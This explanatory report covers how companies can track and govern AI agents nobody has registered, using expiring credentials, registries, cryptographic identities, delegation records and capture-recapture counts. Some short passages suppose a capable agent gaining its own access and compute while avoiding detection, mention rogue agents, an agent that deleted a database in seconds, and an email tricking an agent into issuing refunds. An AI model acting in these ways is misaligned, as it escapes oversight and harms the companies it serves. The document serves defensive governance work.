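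The chance that all five steps happen depends heavily on whether they are independent. If they were, and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all five would be 1 in 10 billion for any one agent. But a highly capable agent might find its own access and computing power, and might be hard to notice. If capability still had a 1 in 100 chance, but each of the other four steps had a 1 in 2 chance once an agent was capable, the chance of all five would be 1 in 1,600 (0.01 × 0.5^4). Both figures are illustrative, not estimates. The second is about six million times the first because it assumes that capability makes the other steps much more likely, and people who disagree about the danger of unlisted agents often disagree about that assumption.

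Ordinary agents could also cause serious harm if many of them failed at once. OpenAI's paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that handles loan approvals and fails 1 percent of the time, with a few employees to deal with the failures. If every copy fails at once, those employees can't keep up and lending stops. Unlisted agents would make this worse because a company that doesn't know which tasks it has given to agents can't plan for their failure. The harm could be severe if this happened at many banks or hospitals on the same day.

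### Breaches and waste

Many people who manage machine identities would find all this far-fetched. In their experience, which the record supports, sprawl leads to stolen data, failed services and bills for software that nobody uses. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65 percent of organizations had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. All of those organizations reported some effect on the business, most commonly exposed data. Forgotten machine accounts have caused similar trouble for years, and none of the published incidents came close to a catastrophe.

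This record is good evidence about forgotten credentials but weaker evidence about forgotten agents, because an agent can act without an attacker controlling it. The record for agents is also short, so it would probably not include an event that happens once in 50 years. Still, anyone who expects ordinary sprawl to lead to disaster has to explain why it has caused only ordinary harm so far.

A stronger reason for doubt is that somebody probably knows about the most dangerous agents. A criminal who runs an agent to attack hospitals knows that it exists and will not register it. A developer testing its most capable model also knows about that model, as OpenAI did in July. Bariach expects any shared environment to contain some agents that have gone rogue and others that were never meant to be safe. A company with a perfect inventory of its own agents would still have to deal with these agents,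 because they belong to someone else.

Sprawl could still help such an agent by leaving old keys for it to find and other unexplained agents for it to blend in with. Suppose a security team has time to investigate 20 unexplained agents a week and its systems find 100. If the team picks at random, a dangerous agent among them has a 1 in 5 chance of being investigated that week. If better records explained 80 of the 100, the team could investigate all of the other 20.

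## What can be done when no list is complete?

A company can make each agent's access expire unless a person renews it, which cuts off forgotten agents without anyone having to find them. It can also refuse credentials to agents that nobody has registered, and estimate how many agents its searches have missed. These measures work much less well against agents that use an employee's login. No published study appears to have measured how much any of these measures reduces the number of lost agents, so most of the evidence comes from similar measures for other software.

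### Credentials that expire

If sales-sync had run on the cloud platform with a token that the platform renewed every hour, its access would have ended within an hour of somebody switching off the server. Lena's colleague in the warehouse would have had no permanent key to copy and would have had to ask for access, so someone would have learned that the stock report existed.

The best data on adoption concern software pipelines, the automated steps that test and publish a company's code. With keyless authentication, a service such as GitHub Actions confirms the pipeline's identity, and the cloud platform checks that confirmation and returns a short-lived credential. Datadog examined how organizations that use GitHub Actions signed in to the three largest cloud platforms in 2026.

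| Platform | Keyless only | Keyless and long-lived keys | Long-lived keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The share of organizations on AWS that use only keyless authentication rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 45 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. At that pace, the rest would switch by about 2032, though the last to switch will probably be those that find it hardest. On Azure, most organizations use some keyless authentication, but nearly all of them also keep long-lived keys. A company in that group may have moved anywhere from one pipeline to all but one.

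Many companies still use long-lived keys to reach AI models. Datadog found them at nearly half of the organizations using Google's Gemini, but at only 17 percent of those using Amazon Bedrock. Azure creates such keys automatically with each AI resource, and 97 percent of organizations leave that setting alone. Some may never use the keys, but the figure suggests that few companies change a default, even an insecure one.

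Short-lived credentials don't stop a forgotten agent that is still running. In Google Cloud's system for agents, each agent's certificate lasts 24 hours, but the platform renews it automatically, so a forgotten agent could keep getting new certificates for years. Expiry mainly removes access from programs that have stopped and from anyone who copied a credential earlier. In the stock formula for unlisted identities, expiry shortens the life of stray credentials but not of the agents themselves.

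Attackers can also steal short-lived credentials. Datadog describes malware called Shai-Hulud, which spreads through software packages and collects them from the cloud machines it infects. An hour is plenty of time for an attacker to use a stolen credential, since software can act within seconds. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine.

### Web certificates as a precedent

The certificates that websites show to browsers are the largest test of shorter lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029 (Helme). The Forum is a voluntary body of certificate issuers and companies whose software, such as browsers, relies on certificates. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July that the 398-day limit no longer applied.

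The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records the facts as of the day it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. A company that sells its web address but keeps a valid certificate for it could impersonate the new owner's site until the certificate expires. If such changes happen at random, an outdated certificate stays valid after the change for half its lifetime on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and 23.5 under the new one. An agent's permissions can become outdated in the same way when its task changes.

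Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but the Forum considers revocation unreliable. Issuers don't always revoke on time, and browsers have to check each certificate's status with an outside service, whereas they need only the current date to tell whether it has expired.

Shorter lifetimes also push companies to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, has offered 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt now also offers 6-day certificates, but the vast majority of its certificates still last the default 90 days. It will reduce the maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028.

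Web certificates are also a precedent for keeping a nearly complete list. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and used its keys to create hundreds of fraudulent certificates. In response, the industry developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. agwa.name, a website on certificates, describes how it works:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends its details to several public logs.
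2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
3. The issuer puts the receipts in the certificate.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks for enough receipts and refuses to load the page if they are missing.

Issuers log billions of certificates a year this way. The list is nearly complete because an unlogged certificate is useless for a public website, so nobody has to search for certificates that their owners forgot to report.

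However, a complete list is useful only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare runs one of these logs and sells alerts based on them, but it noticed the certificates only in September 2025, after outsiders reported them. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company's alerts didn't cover certificates for numeric addresses, and it had too many certificates for staff to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the 12 certificates.

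Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 don't. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked in any of those programs that trusted Fina.

A company could create a private version for its agents. If the furniture retailer's payment system accepted only credentials from a central registry, every agent that made a payment under its own identity would be on the list. The retailer would learn nothing about agents using an old database that accepts any valid password.

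### Registration and a responsible person

Microsoft sells a registry of this kind, called Entra Agent ID. It gives an agent its own account, separate from any employee's. According to Microsoft's documentation, each account must have at least one sponsor, a person responsible for deciding how long the account should exist and what it may access.

The system also lets a company set an end date for access. Suppose the retailer gives its pricing agent 90 days of access to the sales database. As the date approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can ask for an extension, which may need someone else's approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. If the sponsor leaves the company, responsibility passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's overview.

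An end date reverses the incentive that kept sales-sync running. Access ends if nobody acts, so anyone who wants to keep the agent has to say so.

Renewal can become a formality, though. A manager who sponsors 40 agents, each with 90 days of access, would get about 160 requests a year (40 × 365 / 90). If Lena's manager inherited an agent he had never heard of, he might approve every request to avoid breaking something. The end date also applies only to access the company grants in this way. An agent may have other permissions inherited from its blueprint, the template Microsoft uses to create agent accounts.

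Microsoft is testing a second safeguard for agents that nobody uses. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent website that tracks changes to the company's documentation, describes a preview policy that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's account after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An agent that runs only in January would lose access every spring, but its owner could restore it before the next January. The policy wouldn't affect a forgotten agent that runs every night.

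Even within Microsoft's own products, one account can represent several agents. In Foundry, a service for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when someone publishes it. The retailer could have ten test agents listed under a single entry. Microsoft's documentation describes what the system can do, but not how many companies set end dates or how often sponsors let access lapse.

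### Proving which program is running

A registry also needs a way to confirm that a program requesting access is the registered agent. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs cryptographic identities, does this without a stored password. When a program requests an identity, the issuing software checks properties of the process, such as where it is running, then gives it a short-lived document that other systems can verify.

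Google Cloud's identity system for agents is based on SPIFFE. It derives each agent's identifier from the place where the agent runs and ties its access tokens to its certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it elsewhere. Developers can't create long-lived keys for these identities, though they can for ordinary service accounts.

After an agent is deleted, the permissions that administrators granted it remain as inactive entries until someone removes them. A replacement agent gets a new identifier even if its name and code are the same, so it can't inherit the old permissions by accident. The leftover entries are mostly clutter, but they make it harder for a reviewer to see which permissions matter.

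Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with the related WIMSE work, as the only production-ready option among the protocols they compared. They note that it authenticates "the container and not the content". If a malicious email tricks the retailer's support agent into issuing refunds, the agent's identity document will still be valid.

### Recording who delegated to whom

When agents pass work to one another, giving each agent an identity isn't enough to show who authorized an action. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping a delegation graph, a record of who holds authority and who gave it to them. Suppose a buyer asks the retailer's pricing agent to compare suppliers, and it passes the job to a research agent, which starts another agent to read websites. The graph would have a link for each handover. In a well-designed system, each handover would also narrow the permissions, so the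 last agent could read websites but not change prices.

A delegation graph can help a company find agents missing from its inventory. If the inventory lists the pricing agent but not the research agent, the link between them shows that the research agent is missing. The retailer could also follow the links to find everything that depends on the pricing agent before switching it off. But the graph would not reveal a separate group of agents that never received work from a listed agent.

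*Who Governs the Machine?* describes a stricter version called ARIA, in which each delegation is a separate record that others can verify cryptographically. Existing standards don't go that far, and OAuth handles only single handovers well, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented systems could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person had delegated, and let the person challenge them afterwards.

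NIST is working on practical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies should identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to people. They are considering existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth. Some of their questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should stay the same or change with each task.

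The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI). The center plans to produce a voluntary guide with working examples. The first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the guide might help the retailer manage its pricing agent, but not identify a stranger's shopping agent on its website.

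### When an agent borrows a person's login

An agent that orders fabric with a buyer's login never requests its own credential, so it doesn't appear in a registry. Its access has no separate end date, and no delegation record shows that the buyer handed over the task. The security team can stop the agent only by changing the buyer's password or locking her account, which also stops her from working.

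NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that confusion over who did what is a particular problem for financial transactions and health information, where organizations need firm evidence. Running an agent under an employee's account on a laptop has similar effects, because the agent can do everything the employee can. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach.

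A better arrangement is to let the agent act for the employee under its own identity. Google Cloud's system does this and records both identities in its logs. In some configurations, the agent never receives the employee's credentials, because a gateway adds them to the agent's requests.

Companies still have to write their rules carefully. In Microsoft's system, access rules aimed at agents don't apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the system treats the user as the one signing in. If the retailer used such a rule to ban agents from the payroll database, an agent working for the payroll manager could still get in. The retailer would also need a rule covering the manager.

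Asking people to approve each action isn't a complete solution either. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Agents can also use these requests to ask for passwords, which would bring back the original problem.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing the results of two searches. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of a population when they can't catch every animal. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

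Suppose one scan of a company's systems finds 400 agents, a second finds 300, and 200 appear in both. The first scan found 200 of the second scan's 300 agents, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all agents, the total is 400 / (2/3) = 600. In general,

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two scans found, and *m* is the number in both. Here *N* = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. The scans found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different agents, so about 100 were in neither.

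The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95 percent range of roughly 565 to 635, but that range accounts only for chance. The larger danger is that the method is wrong to assume that an agent found by the first scan is no more likely than any other agent to be found by the second. In practice, both scans probably find agents on a company's cloud platform more easily than agents on laptops.

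Suppose a company has 500 cloud agents and 500 laptop agents, and each scan independently finds 80 percent of the cloud agents and 10 percent of the laptop agents.

| | Cloud | Laptops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that exist | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by each scan | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Found by both | 320 | 5 | 325 |

The estimate is 450 × 450 / 325 ≈ 623, although the true number is 1,000. The scans found 575 different agents, so the company would think it had missed about 48 when it had missed 425. The overlap is misleadingly large because both scans found the same easy-to-detect agents. If neither scan could detect agents on laptops, the estimate would leave out all 500 of them.

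The estimate can also be too high if the two scans list the same agent under different names and the company fails to match the entries. In the first example, missing 50 of the 200 matches would raise the estimate from 600 to 800. Sub-agents that stop between the scans also raise the estimate, so the company should run both scans at about the same time and count configured agents instead of individual runs.

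The two searches should rely on different kinds of evidence, such as network traffic and model providers' bills. A thorough check of a random sample is even better. If inspectors examine 50 of a company's 1,000 laptops and find 15 agents that both searches missed, that suggests there are about 300 such agents on all the laptops (15 / 50 × 1,000). Inspectors would still miss agents on employees' personal devices. No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to count a company's AI agents, although any company with two separate searches could try it.

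### What these measures cost

Shorter lifetimes create more chances for renewal to fail. A company with 1,000 web certificates would renew about 920 a year under the old 398-day limit, and about 7,770 under the 47-day limit. To keep the number of failures the same, each renewal would have to be about 8.5 times less likely to fail. Automation may well achieve this, and staff are more likely to notice a fault in a task that runs every few weeks than in one that runs once a year. But when automatic renewal fails unnoticed, as it did at ImprovMX, a short lifetime leaves less time to fix it.

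Good records of agents also contain information about the people who use them. A log that names an agent and its user would help the retailer trace a bad order, but it could reveal that an employee had asked an assistant about an illness or another job. A public log like the one for certificates would show competitors which agents the retailer was using. Keeping the logs private and deleting them early would reduce both risks, but investigators may need old entries if intruders go unnoticed for months, as they did at Microsoft.

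Whoever issues identities gains power over everyone who depends on them. In the vote on 47-day certificates, 25 issuers voted in favor and five abstained. The only voters on the browser side were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. All four voted yes, though the Forum's rules required only three of their votes. Their decision applies to every website that needs browsers to trust it.

Microsoft can disable an agent's identity if it detects abuse or a breach of its terms, according to the software company Rencore. A developer who disables an agent blueprint everywhere can also stop agents at other companies that use it. This would help if the agents were dangerous, but a mistake could interrupt many businesses at once.

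Having many issuers spreads this power but adds weak points. By Cloudflare's account of the Fina case, Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Apple's and Mozilla's software and Google's Chrome and Android did not. Cloudflare's conclusion that one bad issuer can put everyone at risk is therefore somewhat overstated. Still, a company that accepted agent identities from 50 issuers would have to trust the least careful of them.

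Strict rules can also push people into less secure practices. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that the Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained from the certificate vote partly because it feared that sites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption. Gartner similarly argues about agents that employees who can't do their work with approved tools will probably turn to riskier, unapproved ones. NIST concludes that for consumers, the "secure path" must also be the "easy path".

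Suppose the retailer has 100 agents and lists 80 of them. It then requires a two-week review for each agent, and the owners of 30 listed agents move them to personal accounts that the retailer's scans can't see. The inventory now covers only 50 of the 100 agents. But the scans can find only 70, so the retailer would calculate its coverage as 71 percent (50 / 70).

Automatic registration gives owners less reason to leave the registry. In September 2026, Microsoft began moving agents built with its Copilot Studio tool to their own identities without waiting for their owners to apply.
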